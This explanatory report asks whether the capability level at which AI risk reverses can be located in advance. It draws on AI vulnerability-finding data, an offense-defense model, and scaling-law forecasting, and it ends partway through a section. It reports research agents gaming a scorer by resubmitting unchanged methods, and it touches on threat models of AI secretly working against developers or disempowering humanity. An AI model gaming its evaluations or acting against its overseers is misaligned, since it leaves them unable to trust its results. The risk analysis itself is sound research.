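# Whether the capability level at which AI risk reverses can be located in advance

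## What does it mean for AI risk to reverse at a capability level?

Some abilities of artificial intelligence (AI) systems lower a risk at low levels and raise it at higher ones, while others do the opposite. Anyone deciding whether to train or release a stronger model would like to know, before a model reaches it, the level at which the effect reverses. A recent example comes from computer security.

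A vulnerability is a mistake in software that lets an outsider read data or take over the machine, and an exploit is a working method of abusing it. Finding vulnerabilities helps both defenders and attackers, while writing exploits mostly helps attackers. In early 2026, Anthropic's language model Claude Opus 4.6 was good at finding vulnerabilities but poor at exploiting them. In several hundred attempts, it produced only two working exploits from vulnerabilities it had found in the part of the Firefox browser that runs JavaScript. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, repeated the experiment with a newer model, Claude Mythos Preview, and counted 181 working exploits. Anthropic had not trained the newer model specifically to write exploits. The researchers attribute the increase to general improvements in code, reasoning and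 autonomy, which also made the model better at repairing vulnerabilities.

Anthropic held back a general release. Through Project Glasswing, it gave the model first to a group of companies and open-source developers so they could start fixing flaws before similar models became common. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) write in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* that the exploits worried them more than the flaw-finding did.

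The figures show a steep rise in one harmful ability, against one target, in tests that the developer ran on its own product. They don't establish that the effect on risk changed sign somewhere between the two models. Anthropic also reports that Mythos Preview found thousands of previously unknown flaws, many of them critical, which defenders can now fix. Carlini and colleagues expect defenders to gain the advantage eventually, as they did with fuzzers, programs that feed software random input and watch for crashes. Whether risk reversed depends on the difference between the harm the model adds and the harm it helps defenders prevent.

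### Turning points and crossing points

Let c stand for a model's level in some capability. The harmful effect, H(c), is the risk that the capability creates at that level. The protective effect, P(c), is the risk that it removes, in the same unit, for instance expected damage per year. The risk contribution is what remains after subtraction:

R(c) = H(c) − P(c)

A negative R means the world faces less risk with the capability than without it. R does not include the money a model earns or the science it speeds up, unless these make some harm more or less likely.

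"Reversal" can then mean two things. The turning point is the capability level at which further gains stop lowering risk and start raising it, or vice versa. At that level, H and P have equal slopes, H′(c) = P′(c), and the steeper curve becomes the shallower one. The crossing point is the level at which R passes through zero, so that H(c) = P(c). An example with invented numbers shows how far apart the two points can be.

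| Level c | H(c) | P(c) | R(c) | Change in R from the level before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | |
| 1 | 1 | 3 | −2 | −2 |
| 2 | 2 | 6 | −4 | −2 |
| 3 | 4 | 9 | −5 | −1 |
| 4 | 8 | 11 | −3 | +2 |
| 5 | 15 | 12 | +3 | +6 |
| 6 | 25 | 13 | +12 | +9 |
| 7 | 29 | 24 | +5 | −7 |
| 8 | 31 | 36 | −5 | −10 |

Up to level 3, each step adds more protection than harm. From level 3 to level 4, harm grows by 4 and protection by 2, so the turning point is at about level 3. But R is still −3 at level 4 and doesn't reach zero until about halfway between levels 4 and 5. Between level 3 and that crossing, the world is safer than it would be without the capability, but each further gain makes it less safe.

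Which point to look for depends on the decision. A developer who has a level-3 model and is considering a level-4 one should care about the slope, because the step adds 2 units of risk even though the total stays below zero. A government considering whether the world would be better off without such models needs the crossing point. Where the difference does not matter, "reversal level" can refer to either.

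Danger thresholds, the capability levels at which AI companies' policies call for stronger safeguards, correspond to neither, since they depend on H alone. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, likewise define risk as the likelihood and severity of harm, and consider benefits only when deciding how much risk to accept. In the table, H reaches 8 at level 4, so a danger threshold set at H = 8 would be at level 4 whether P were 0 or 100.

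The last rows of the table show a second reversal, in the other direction. If models begin to repair code reliably without help at level 7, protection rises sharply. R then peaks near level 6 and falls back through zero between levels 7 and 8.

AI risk may have reversed in this way for curl, a widely used program for transferring data. In *High-Quality Chaos* (2026), its maintainer reports that the project received so many worthless AI-written vulnerability reports through 2025 that it ended its bug bounty, which paid for valid reports, on February 1, 2026. From March, reports arrived at about twice the 2025 rate and almost all showed signs of AI use, but 15 to 16% identified real vulnerabilities, at least as high a share as before AI. Weaker AI had wasted the maintainers' time, while stronger AI helped them find flaws to fix. The maintainer also sees a possible further reversal, since attackers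 can use the same tools to find the same flaws before projects have the staff to repair them. The evidence is one person's account, supported by an informal poll of other projects, and it covers reports rather than damage. Better AI was also not the only change, because ending the bounty payments had removed a reason to send junk.

A reversal need not exist at all. Carlsmith, in *AI for AI safety*, considers the risk that AI systems take power from humanity, and describes a "sweet spot": a range in which systems can greatly improve safety research, security and coordination but still cannot disempower humanity, given the defences in place. He also sets out the view that there is no such range, because systems able to do the one could already do the other. If that is right, P stays small until H is large, R may never dip below zero, and there is nothing to locate. (The upper edge of Carlsmith's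 range marks where a particular harm becomes possible, which is a fact about H; he does not subtract anything from it.)

Some numerical estimates of H exist. *Why do misalignment risks increase as AIs get more capable?*, a post from the AI safety research group Redwood Research, gives its author's guesses for systems that might secretly work against their developers. Without specific countermeasures, systems that triple the pace of AI research would carry a risk about as bad as a 0.25% chance of AI takeover. The guess rises to 5% for systems that multiply the pace by ten, and to 25% for systems just able to automate the research fully. For cybercrime, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) combines expert estimates of how much attackers gain from AI at two capability levels, the state of the art and a more advanced level, and total risk is higher at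 the second. Both sets of estimates rise with capability, as one would expect, but neither could have shown a reversal because neither includes an estimate of P to subtract from H.

The sign of R is hard to determine even after the event. In October 2026 news broke of a severe flaw in PHP, the language behind tens of millions of web applications. Two members of an OpenAI-led defence consortium had already found it independently, with the help of AI. According to Hindustan Times' *Is the internet still safe?*, an accidentally released video then let other people, also using AI, work out how to exploit the flaw before the repair was ready, so the same ability helped both sides. The Times Leader editorial *Fears of an AI cyber apocalypse are a bit premature* argues that defenders nonetheless hold at least a temporary advantage, and cites a Google finding that attackers had exploited only about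 0.2% of the vulnerabilities found. That figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because monthly disclosures roughly doubled over the first half of the year and the share would have shrunk even if attacks had held steady.

H and P also depend on conditions other than capability. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) describes the relation between capability and societal risk as highly context-dependent. If companies install repairs more slowly, H rises at every c, and the reversal level moves even though no model has improved.

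### What can stand in for capability

Nobody can measure a model's capability level, c, directly. Knowing how a language model is made helps explain what people measure instead.

A model begins as a very large set of adjustable numbers. In pretraining, the model repeatedly predicts what comes next in an enormous quantity of text, and a computer adjusts the numbers after each prediction to improve later ones. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller set of chosen examples, or on attempts that earn a reward, and it trains the text predictor to act as an assistant or write programs. Scaffolding is software around the model that gives it tools, memory and repeated attempts. Elicitation is the effort to bring out what a model can do through prompting, tools, fine-tuning and computing time.

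Carlini and colleagues' work shows how much the last two matter. Their scaffold put a target program in a container without internet access, let Mythos Preview read and run the code, pointed each copy of the model at a different file, and had a final copy check the reports. About a thousand runs on OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security, cost under $20,000 and found a 27-year-old flaw that lets an attacker crash the machine, along with several dozen other findings. The run that found the old flaw cost under $50, but nobody could have known beforehand which run it would be. A tester who had paid for only one run would very likely have missed the flaw and would have rated the same model lower.

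Training compute, the number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model, is the least direct measure of capability and the easiest to get. Koessler and colleagues describe compute as an imperfect proxy for capability, and capability as an imperfect proxy for risk. The great advantage of compute is that a developer can calculate it before a training run starts. The European Union's AI Act uses a figure of 10²⁵ operations to pick out models for closer scrutiny. Koessler and colleagues approve of this use, but they would not let compute alone determine whether a model may go ahead. Compute seems to be becoming a worse proxy for capability, because a count of pretraining operations leaves out techniques that developers apply after the initial training, such as refining a model for specific tasks or letting it use more computing power when it answers. According to the *International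 AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), improvements increasingly come from these techniques.

Pretraining loss measures how far off a model's predictions are, on average, over a body of text. A lower loss is better, and developers can track it throughout the run. But the text covers everything from recipes to case law, and exploit code makes up a tiny part of it, so a model could get much better at writing exploit code while the average barely changed. Fine-tuning can then change that skill again after the developer has recorded the loss.

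A benchmark, a fixed set of problems with a marking scheme, comes closer to measuring the ability in question, but Carlini and colleagues ran into a couple of its limits. Mythos Preview solved most of the problems in their existing benchmarks, and a test that a model nearly completes cannot distinguish it from a stronger one. Tests built on known vulnerabilities also leave open whether the model worked out the answer or remembered it from its training text, which is partly why the researchers turned to flaws that nobody had yet found. Even a perfect score would measure c, not R. For the extreme case of existential risk, *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) treats benchmark results as evidence about capabilities but not as a direct measure of the risk, and adds that greater capability may strengthen safeguards.

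The length of task completed is the time a skilled person would need for the tasks that a model finishes at a fixed success rate, often 50%. It puts weak and strong models on one scale in a familiar unit, but the result depends on the choice of tasks and success rate. A 50% success rate may be enough for an attacker who can try again, but a defender cannot release a repair that works only half the time. So a model might reach a given task length when it has most of its H but still lacks much of its P.

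All four measures assume that capability is one quantity. Opus 4.6 was a counterexample, since it was strong at finding flaws but weak at exploiting them. A commenter on Carlsmith's essay calls the single scale an obvious oversimplification, though a reasonable one in a toy model, and the same seems true of R(c). If c combines skills that grow at different speeds, two models with the same score can be on opposite sides of a reversal.

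### Four meanings of "in advance"

A forecast is more useful when its recipient can still act on it. Before training, the developer has a plan, a compute budget and results from smaller models. A warning is most useful at this stage because the developer can still decide not to build the model, but it also rests on the least evidence because there is no model to test yet.

During training, the developer can see the loss and test checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved partway through. The developer can still stop, but would lose the computing time already spent. A checkpoint from pretraining has had none of the later fine-tuning, however, so it may show much less capability than the finished model will.

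Before release, testers can put full effort into eliciting the trained model's capabilities. Carlini and colleagues report about a month of such testing on Anthropic's Mythos Preview. That was early enough to keep the model from most outside attackers. It may be late for the risk that a system works against its own developer, since the developer's staff can be using the system heavily before release. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also finds that reliable testing at this stage has become harder.

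After a model is released but before it is widely used, only a limited group has it. Project Glasswing tries to use that interval, and its value depends on how long other developers take to catch up. In *I've never hunted for a software vulnerability before*, published on November 23, 2026, Otto (2026), a reporter with no coding experience, described finding a critical flaw in a WordPress plugin that more than 40,000 websites run. It took six hours and two free AI models. A website plugin is a far easier target than a browser, so the episode does not show that free models match Mythos Preview. But for flaws of that kind, the interval had closed within eight months of Glasswing's start, and a warning at that point could only have helped people make repairs faster.

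## What determines the level at which the risk reverses?

The level at which an AI system's risk reverses depends partly on conditions outside the system, such as how quickly people repair software flaws, how many flaws the world's software contains, and who else has the same tools.

*How does the offense-defense balance scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) uses a model from political science to examine what happens to an attack when the attacker and the defender increase their investments in the same proportion. Garfinkel and Dafoe argue that the outcome depends on the size of the investments as well as their ratio. An older definition assumed that only the ratio matters, so if $3 million of attack just offsets $1 million of defence, $6 million just offsets $2 million. But a wall along half a border is easy to walk around, so a wall along the whole border is worth much more than twice as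 much. Garfinkel and Dafoe conclude that in ground invasions and one kind of cyberattack, growth in investment on both sides first helps attackers and later helps defenders.

An AI tool that helps everyone find software flaws works like an increase in effort by both attackers and defenders. In the cyberattack model, risk therefore rises first and falls later, with a turning point and a crossing point.

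### Both sides search for the same flaws

The model concerns zero-days, flaws that the developers and users of a program do not know about. An attacker gains one by finding a flaw that no defender has found. Let N be the number of flaws in the defenders' software, A the attackers' effort and D the defenders' effort, in units such that one unit finds one flaw on average. The expected number of zero-days is

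E[S] = min(N, A) × (N − min(N, D)) / N

The first factor is the number of flaws that attackers find, which cannot exceed N. The second is the share of all flaws that defenders have missed. Multiplying the two is correct if each side finds flaws at random and independently.

Now let both sides make the same effort x, with x no greater than N. The formula becomes

S(x) = x(N − x)/N = x − x²/N

Here x is the number of vulnerabilities attackers find, and x²/N is the number of those that defenders have also found. This overlap is tiny at first but grows with the square of effort. The number of zero-days attackers hold therefore rises until x = N/2, where the slope, 1 − 2x/N, reaches zero and they hold N/4. It then falls to zero at x = N, where defenders have found everything attackers have.

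Suppose both sides start at x = 20 and a new tool multiplies both efforts by the same amount.

| Tool multiplies effort by | x | Zero-days if N = 100 | Zero-days if N = 400 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no tool) | 20 | 16 | 19 |
| 2.5 | 50 | 25 | 44 |
| 4 | 80 | 16 | 64 |
| 5 | 100 | 0 | 75 |
| 10 | 200 | 0 | 100 |
| 19 | 380 | 0 | 19 |
| 20 | 400 | 0 | 0 |

With N = 100, the turning point is at 2.5 times the original effort, and the crossing point, where risk returns to its starting value, is at 4 times. With N = 400, they are at 10 and 19 times. Before the tool arrives, the two cases have similar numbers of zero-days, 16 with N = 100 and 19 with N = 400. A tool that multiplies effort by five would eliminate zero-days in the first case and roughly quadruple them in the second.

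The number of flaws, N, isn't known beforehand, but it can be estimated the way biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake, by searching twice independently and counting how many finds coincide. Two searches that each find 20 flaws should have about 4 in common if N is 100 and about 1 if N is 400. Distinguishing a crossing at 4 times from one at 19 times therefore depends on a difference of about three shared flaws, and an overlap of two would be unsurprising in either case. If both searchers used the same AI model, they would probably find more of the same flaws, which would make N look smaller and the reversal look nearer than they are.

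Early experience can also be misleading. Garfinkel and Dafoe discuss a claim by Eric Rescorla, who studied the economics of finding flaws, that attackers rarely rediscover what defenders find, so more searching by both sides would strongly favour attackers. In their model, this holds at low effort. With N = 400, each flaw that defenders find deprives attackers of only 0.05 zero-days on average when attackers are at 20, but 0.5 when attackers are at 200. Someone who measured the benefit of defensive searching at the lower level and assumed it would stay the same would miss the reversal.

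The example also assumed that attackers and defenders put in equal effort. If defenders always put in three times as much effort as attackers, and attackers start at 20, then with N = 100 any improvement in the tool lowers risk. With N = 400, risk still rises until the tool has multiplied effort by 3.3, then falls back to its starting value at 5.7. Giving defenders a new model before anyone else is an attempt to raise the ratio of their effort to attackers' effort.

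The level at which the risk reverses also depends on what counts as a successful attack. An attacker who needs only one way into a system is hardly worse off with nine zero-days than with sixteen. With N = 100, an attacker needs an effort of N/(N − D) to expect one zero-day, or 1.25 when defenders are at 20, 2 when they are at 50, 10 at 90 and 100 at 99. Against this attacker, most of the protection comes as defenders approach 100, well after the total number of zero-days has fallen below its starting level.

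### What happens when the assumptions fail

Garfinkel and Dafoe state three simplifying assumptions: the two sides' discoveries are uncorrelated, no new flaws appear during the period, and the number of flaws each side finds grows in proportion to its effort until none remain. The formula also assumes that every flaw defenders find gets fixed. Garfinkel and Dafoe report that reasonable changes to the stated assumptions leave the basic mechanism intact. But the turning point can still move a long way, as these calculations for N = 100 and a starting effort of 20 show.

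| Change to the model | Turning point | Crossing point |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.5 times | 4 times |
| Searchers often find the same flaw again | 3.5 times | 8.5 times |
| Defenders repair 90% of the flaws they find | 2.8 times | 4.6 times |
| Defenders repair 50% of the flaws they find | None: risk rises, then levels off | None |
| Flaws multiply as fast as effort | None: risk keeps rising | None |

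The second row replaces steady progress with random search. Once someone has found 80 of 100 flaws, four out of five finds are repeats, so finding all 100 takes far longer.

In the last row, the tool that finds flaws also helps people write software faster, with as many flaws per line as before. If effort and N both double, defenders still cover only a fifth of the flaws, and attackers' zero-days double too. Garfinkel and Dafoe accept this limit. They expect defence to win in the long run only if defenders find most of the flaws in their systems, and do so faster than new ones appear.

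Defenders benefit when they and attackers find the same flaws. Garfinkel and Dafoe suggest that highly optimised tools may produce more of this overlap than people working in their own ways do, so they call the short-term effect of automation ambiguous. Suppose a new tool guarantees that defenders also find 36% of the flaws attackers find, while the rest overlap only by chance. With N = 100, the peak falls from 25 zero-days to 16, which was the starting value, so the tool never increases the number of zero-days above its starting level. With N = 400, the same result would require a guaranteed overlap of 81%.

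The most important assumption is that defenders fix every flaw they find. Let f be the share of the flaws they find that they repair before an attacker can use them. The turning point then moves from N/2 to N/(2f), which is more than N if f is below one half. In that case, risk rises until both sides have found every flaw, and stays there. For a crossing, where risk falls back to its starting level, f must be much higher than one half. With a starting effort of 20, defenders must repair at least 83% of what they find when N = 100, and at least 95% when N = 400. Correlation between the flaws the two sides find doesn't help without repair either, since an attacker can use a flaw that defenders know about but have not fixed.

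Some conflicts have no reversal. Garfinkel and Dafoe consider a warship that uses missiles to defend itself against a missile attack. If A missiles attack and D defend, the expected number of hits is Q × A × (1 − P)^(D/A), where P is the chance that a defending missile stops its target and Q is the chance that an attacking missile hits if nothing stops it. If P = 0.8 and Q = 0.5, ten missiles on each side give one expected hit and a hundred on each side give ten. The expected number of hits always rises when both sides grow in the same proportion.

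In software, the risk reverses because covering a weak point makes it safe and defenders can eventually cover all of them. Missile defence lacks or may lack these two features. Unrepaired flaws undermine the first, and a steady supply of new flaws undermines the second. Neither the failure to repair flaws nor the supply of new ones is a property of the AI system searching for them.

### How fast people repaired the flaws that AI found

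Anthropic's Project Glasswing has produced the first large body of data on f. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026), a post to a security mailing list, relays a count from May 22, 2026, when the company had disclosed 1,596 flaws to 281 open-source projects and knew of 97 patches, or 6% of the flaws. By November 2, Anthropic (2026) counted 629 patches for 5,087 disclosed flaws across 680 projects, or 12%. The share doubled, but the number of disclosed flaws without a known patch also grew, from about 1,500 to about 4,460.

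An f of 12% is far below one half. Taken at face value, it puts this software in the part of the model with no turning point, where attackers have more to use every time both sides get better at discovery.

The figure could be too low or too high. Maintainers had had little time to deal with the latest reports, and some may have fixed flaws without Anthropic's knowledge, so the eventual share should be higher. But Anthropic's *About this dashboard* counts a flaw as patched once the fix is in the project's own code, and users are exposed until they install it.

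*After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), by the security company VulnCheck, counts 217 entries marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger of individual findings, against 37,966 findings in total. Between September 8 and November 2, the ledger gained 11,813 findings and 15 fixes. The overall ratio of 0.6% is too low as an estimate of f, because Anthropic had sent maintainers only a small part of those findings. Of the 7,349 findings that Anthropic had made public, 3% were marked as fixed in the ledger. Using 3% instead of 12% makes little difference to the model, since both are far too low for a reversal.

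People seem to be the constraint. In its first update on the project, Anthropic said that finding flaws had become vastly easier, and that the bottleneck was the human capacity to sort reports, write patches and get them into use. By late May, Techzine reports, maintainers had patched 75 of 530 disclosed flaws that Anthropic rated high or critical, and some had asked the company to slow down. Nobody outside Anthropic had reviewed 21,119 of the first 23,019 candidate flaws, according to Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked*. Outside firms had reviewed the other 1,900, of which about 91% were real.

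The security expert Bruce Schneier questions that account. He found it odd that maintainers had patched almost nothing, and in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (2026) he criticises Anthropic for withholding the details that would let others check. Some of the unpatched reports may also not warrant a patch. VulnCheck notes that curl, the project once swamped by junk reports, rejected 19 of 34 published reports from a newer Anthropic scanning service and confirmed six, all of low severity. Anthropic's rate of confirmed findings includes duplicates and flaws that maintainers have decided not to fix. If many findings are harmless, a low f matters less than the model implies, because N should count only flaws that an attacker could use.

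The missing evidence is about attacks. VulnCheck had traced 442 publicly catalogued flaws to Anthropic and knew of attackers using only two. That is reassuring about those 442, but all of them already have public records. The model's zero-days are flaws that attackers have found and defenders have not closed, which are the hardest to count.

There is also little evidence on correlation. VulnCheck's table shows duplicate entries rising from 2 in September to 1,670 in November, about 4% of all findings. VulnCheck attributes the rise to other people finding and fixing the same flaws while Anthropic's reports are pending. Two AI-assisted defenders also found October's PHP flaw independently. But Anthropic updates its ledger in occasional large batches, so a jump like this may reflect the timing of updates more than new discoveries. It also does not show how often attackers find the same flaws,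 which is the number required for the model.

Organisations that search their own code seem to be in quite a different position. HotHardware's *Anthropic Project Glasswing Targets Safer AI Agents Before They Go Rogue* reports that Mozilla used Mythos Preview on Firefox 150 and patched 271 flaws, more than ten times as many as a comparable scan with an older Claude model had found in Firefox 148. Mozilla had paid engineers and control of the code, though the count doesn't show what share of the flaws it found were patched. HotHardware also reports 2,100 patched vulnerabilities in the first three weeks of Claude Security, a product that scans companies' code and proposes repairs.

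The same AI model, in the same year, could be past the crossing point for a well-staffed browser and far short of it for a library that two volunteers maintain. If AI tools start writing repairs that maintainers can accept without much checking, f will rise with capability, and the risk could reverse for software where no reversal is possible at the 2026 figures. The next section covers how fast the ability to find and exploit flaws is growing, which is only half of what a forecast would need.

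### When AI does the research

The risk from automated research might reverse in the opposite direction. Research agents, AI systems that plan and run experiments themselves, could first lower risk by helping people make AI safer and later raise it by speeding up the development of systems that nobody can control.

The protective effect has some experimental support. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) used research agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 to try to reduce ten known kinds of bad behaviour in small open models, including deception, flattery of the user, and compliance with disguised harmful requests. Five agents worked on each failure in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read earlier work, proposed a training method, trained the model for about half an hour on one processor, and sent the result to a separate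 program for scoring. It then tried again, with access to the other agents' results.

Each method was scored on how much of the gap between the untrained model and perfect performance it closed. Scores were combined across three to five tests, and a method had to improve on every test to score above zero. Methods that clearly damaged general ability did not count. For all ten failures, the top method also beat the untrained model on a test the agents had never seen, and the gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger.

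The researchers also asked 28 people with experience in AI safety to propose methods for seven of the failures, allowing each person up to eight hours. The best automated method beat the best human idea for all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. The agents cost about $4 an hour, compared with $150 for a person. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison favors the agents, because the people could not revise their ideas after seeing a result, while the agents' figure is the best of about 150 noisy attempts.

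A smaller trial more closely resembled the case that matters for stronger systems, in which one generation of AI helps make the next one safe. Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours designing training data for an early version of Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. The resulting model scored 65% on an audit of the ten behaviours, while the released Opus 4.8, after Anthropic's full training, scored 72%.

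These results concern the protective effect, P. The experiment did not measure H, the speed-up that similar agents would give to dangerous development, so it cannot show which side of a reversal today's systems are on. There is reason to expect H to grow faster later, because the agents' method of proposing, training, scoring and repeating works wherever a reliable score exists, as it often does in coding and mathematics. The safety failures that matter most in stronger systems may have no such score, because they were too rare or too minor in weaker models for anyone to build a test. Other failures may appear only when a system works independently for days, which makes each experiment slow. Chen and colleagues therefore worry that alignment will keep improving but more slowly than capability. They also caught agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly by resubmitting an unchanged method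 in the hope of a luckier score, and note that these agents were not trying hard to hide it.

Some writers on AI risk describe the same contest in terms of a "safety tax", the investment in safety that developers need to stay safe at a given level of capability. Progress in most technologies does not change anyone's ability to make this investment. Solar panels, for example, cannot do research or negotiate treaties, however good they become. AI may do both, so progress at one level could change how hard it is to make the next level safe.

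An invented example shows how much the safety tax, the share of research effort that safety requires, can change. Suppose a developer needs one unit of effective safety work for every four units of capability work. If people do all the work, the developer must spend 20% of its research effort on safety. If AI then multiplies the output of capability research by ten and that of safety research by two, the required share rises to 56%. If AI instead multiplies capability output by two and safety output by ten, the share falls to about 5%.

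On this view, the tax is low for the first systems about as capable as people, because they would struggle to gain power while their developers watch for it. It peaks for systems somewhat more capable than people. This is the only stage at which AI might have automated some fields of research almost completely and others hardly at all. Capability research would likely be automated first because its results are easier to score. The tax falls again for much stronger systems, because earlier systems will by then have worked out how to build minds that are safe from the start. Risk would therefore reverse twice as capability increases, rising in the middle range and falling after it.

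The second reversal is more doubtful than the first because it assumes that very strong systems will be good at judgements with no clear right answer, and today's training methods work best where a right answer exists. The argument about the middle range could also partly run the other way, since AI could automate safety research first. The location and height of the peak in risk depend in part on how developers divide their computing power between safety and capabilities research, and on whether they can agree to make large sacrifices for safety when these are needed.

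Redwood Research gives similar reasons for thinking that H depends on more than capability. Stronger systems are riskier partly because companies will use them more, give them more access and check their work less. Risk should also be lower at a given capability level if the systems still reason in text that people can read. Two companies with equally capable systems could therefore be at different points on the curve if they had built and used them differently.

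### How far an error moves the crossing

Estimates of H and P will be wrong by some amount, and it is possible to work out how far a given error moves the crossing point. Call the true crossing c*. Suppose that near c* somebody's estimate of H is too high by e. Their estimate of the risk contribution is then R(c) + e, which reaches zero where the true R(c) equals −e. Close to c*, R is roughly a straight line with slope H′ − P′, so the estimated crossing misses the true one by about

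e / |H′ − P′|

An error in P has the same effect in the opposite direction. An error of 4 moves the crossing by 2 levels if H rises by 3 per level and P by 1, but by 20 levels if H rises by 1.2 and P by 1.

The crossing depends only on the difference between the slopes of H and P, so it is harder to locate for abilities that help both attackers and defenders. For exploit-writing, H rises faster than P, and the crossing is comparatively easy to place. For flaw-finding, the two slopes may be close together over a long range, so a modest error in either curve could put the crossing almost anywhere in that range.

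The rule holds only for small errors. In the vulnerability model with N = 100, the slopes at the crossing differ by 0.6, so an error of 3 zero-days moves the crossing by about 5 units of effort, from 4 times the starting level to roughly 4.25. But if N is really 400, the estimate of R at that point is wrong by 45, and the rule gives a shift of 75 units when the true shift is 300. The linear approximation becomes unreliable at errors much smaller than this. Large errors can also remove a crossing. If a capability lowers risk by at most 5 and the estimate of P is too high by 6 throughout, the apparently safe range does not exist.

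The error in the turning point follows a similar rule: it is the error in the slopes divided by the difference in how fast the slopes change. This rule is usually harder to apply, because slopes come from comparing estimates at neighbouring levels, and each estimate has its own error.

The same error in estimating H can lead to the same risk whether the crossing is easy or hard to locate. Suppose a developer underestimates H by 4 and keeps increasing capability up to the estimated crossing. With slopes of 3 and 1, it overshoots the true crossing by 2 levels, and with slopes of 1.2 and 1.0, by 20 levels, but R ends at 4 in both cases. In the first case, risk rises by 2 per level, which someone might notice. In the second, it rises by only 0.2 per level, so the developer could train many more models before the damage stood out from ordinary variation.

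## Can trends in earlier and smaller models show where the level lies?

A developer planning a new model cannot test it yet, but usually has results from smaller and older models. To estimate from these results where risk reverses, the developer must predict three things: the pretraining loss that a given amount of compute will produce, the test scores that go with that loss, and the harm and protection that go with those scores. Researchers have measured how reliable the first two predictions are. There is very little data for the third, and without it the developer can use a trend to predict when models will reach a given score, but not whether risk reverses at that score.

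### From compute to loss to test scores

The first step relies on a regularity known as a scaling law. When researchers train a series of models in the same way with more and more compute, the loss falls along a smooth curve:

L(C) = E + λC^(−η)

C is training compute. E is the loss that no amount of training can remove, since nobody can predict text perfectly. λ and η are constants that researchers fit to the small models. If η is 0.1, for example, multiplying compute by ten shrinks the gap between L and E to 79% of its original size, and multiplying it by a thousand shrinks the gap to 50%.

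Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues (2024), in *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks*, tested how far such a curve can be extrapolated. They trained 104 models, the largest with 6.9 billion parameters, and predicted the loss of two large ones from experiments that used 300 times less compute. Both predictions were off by about 0.7%.

For the second step they fitted another curve, which links the loss to the share of test questions a model gets wrong:

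Err(L) = ε − k × exp(−γL)

Here ε, k and γ are again constants fitted to the smaller models. Putting the predicted loss from the first formula into the second gives a predicted score for a model that does not exist yet. Averaged over 17 tests, the predictions for the largest models were off by between 0.05% and 2.94%, depending on the training text. On individual tests, the errors ranged from about 2% to 82%. If a model actually gets 25% of the questions wrong, an error of 80% means the forecast was that it would get 45% or 5% wrong.

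The accurate forecast of the average depended partly on which tests were included. Gadre and colleagues picked the 17 tests from a set of 46, keeping those on which a very small model already scored at least 10 points above chance. This is a sensible way to avoid fitting noise, but it would exclude a dangerous skill that small models lack altogether. Fitting the second curve well also required a fairly large model. Without the 1.4-billion-parameter model in the fit, the error in one forecast of the average rose from 0.05% to 10.64%. The loss forecasts were also often poor when models trained on filtered English text were tested on computer code, which matters for forecasting exploit-writing.

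In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) re-examined all 46 tests. Scores improved smoothly and predictably on only 18 (39%). On the other 28, scores fell as models grew, changed direction, jumped suddenly, or followed no clear trend.

They also found that the choice of text for measuring loss could reverse a result. On a test of answering questions in conversation, models trained on one collection of text seemed to improve sooner than models trained on another when the researchers measured loss on web pages. The order flipped when they measured loss on programming code, even though the models and their answers were the same. Results also differed between research groups. One common-sense test gave a clean trend in one group's models and an up-and-down curve in another's, though the groups had used different numbers of answer choices, among other differences.

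The 39% figure comes from one set of small models, and Lourie and colleagues limit their claim to current practice. Better methods do improve forecasts. In *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026) trained a small neural network on the records of other models' training runs. It forecasts the test scores for the rest of a new run from the scores in the first 20% and the model's success at predicting each of 256,000 individual words. Its average error over 66 tests was 1.99 percentage points, compared with 3.56 for the usual S-shaped curve, even though the researchers gave the curve the true future loss. The network's 80% ranges contained the right answer 77.6% of the time, so its uncertainty estimates were also fairly accurate.

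This suggests that part of the problem Lourie and colleagues found comes from averaging the loss and assuming a simple curve. But the largest model in the study had 12 billion parameters, and the best-known tests in it are quizzes on science and common sense. The method also requires a training run to be under way, so it could give a warning during training but not before.

### Forecasts from models that already exist

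Small training runs are expensive, and outsiders cannot repeat the leading companies' runs. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) used existing public models instead of training new ones. The researchers collected the scores of 77 models from 21 families on common tests and looked for the weighted averages that best accounted for the differences between models. A single average, which they interpreted as general capability, accounted for nearly 80% of the variation. Adding two more, for reasoning and programming, brought this to about 97%.

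According to Ruan and colleagues, model families differ in how efficiently they turn compute into these few capabilities, but two models with the same capabilities should do about equally well on a harder task, whoever built them. They fitted this relation on 47 weaker models and used it to predict the scores of 30 stronger ones. The predictions were much better than those from compute alone, including on tasks that other researchers had called unpredictable. They published their curves in May 2024 and later tested them on 20 newer models, whose scores the curves also predicted well. They could also use models that performed much worse than GPT-4 to predict its score on two collections of agent tasks, which require a model to act over many steps.

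This is good evidence that skills move together, but it gives less notice than it seems to, because a model from a new family has to exist before its scores can be predicted. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) points out that a forecaster has to run such a model on the ordinary tests before predicting its score on the harder ones.

Pimpale and colleagues forecast test scores from release dates alone. They fitted a straight line from release date to a model's rating on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers and vote for the better one. Then they fitted an S-shaped curve from that rating to the test score. On older models, this method had a typical error of 9.5 percentage points, compared with 12.5 for predicting the score directly from the date. Some of these trials looked only two months ahead, so they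 provide little evidence about longer forecasts.

Forecasts published in February 2025 covered three tests of agents. The "simple setup" gives a model a few basic tools, while the "best setup" uses the strongest publicly known scaffolding.

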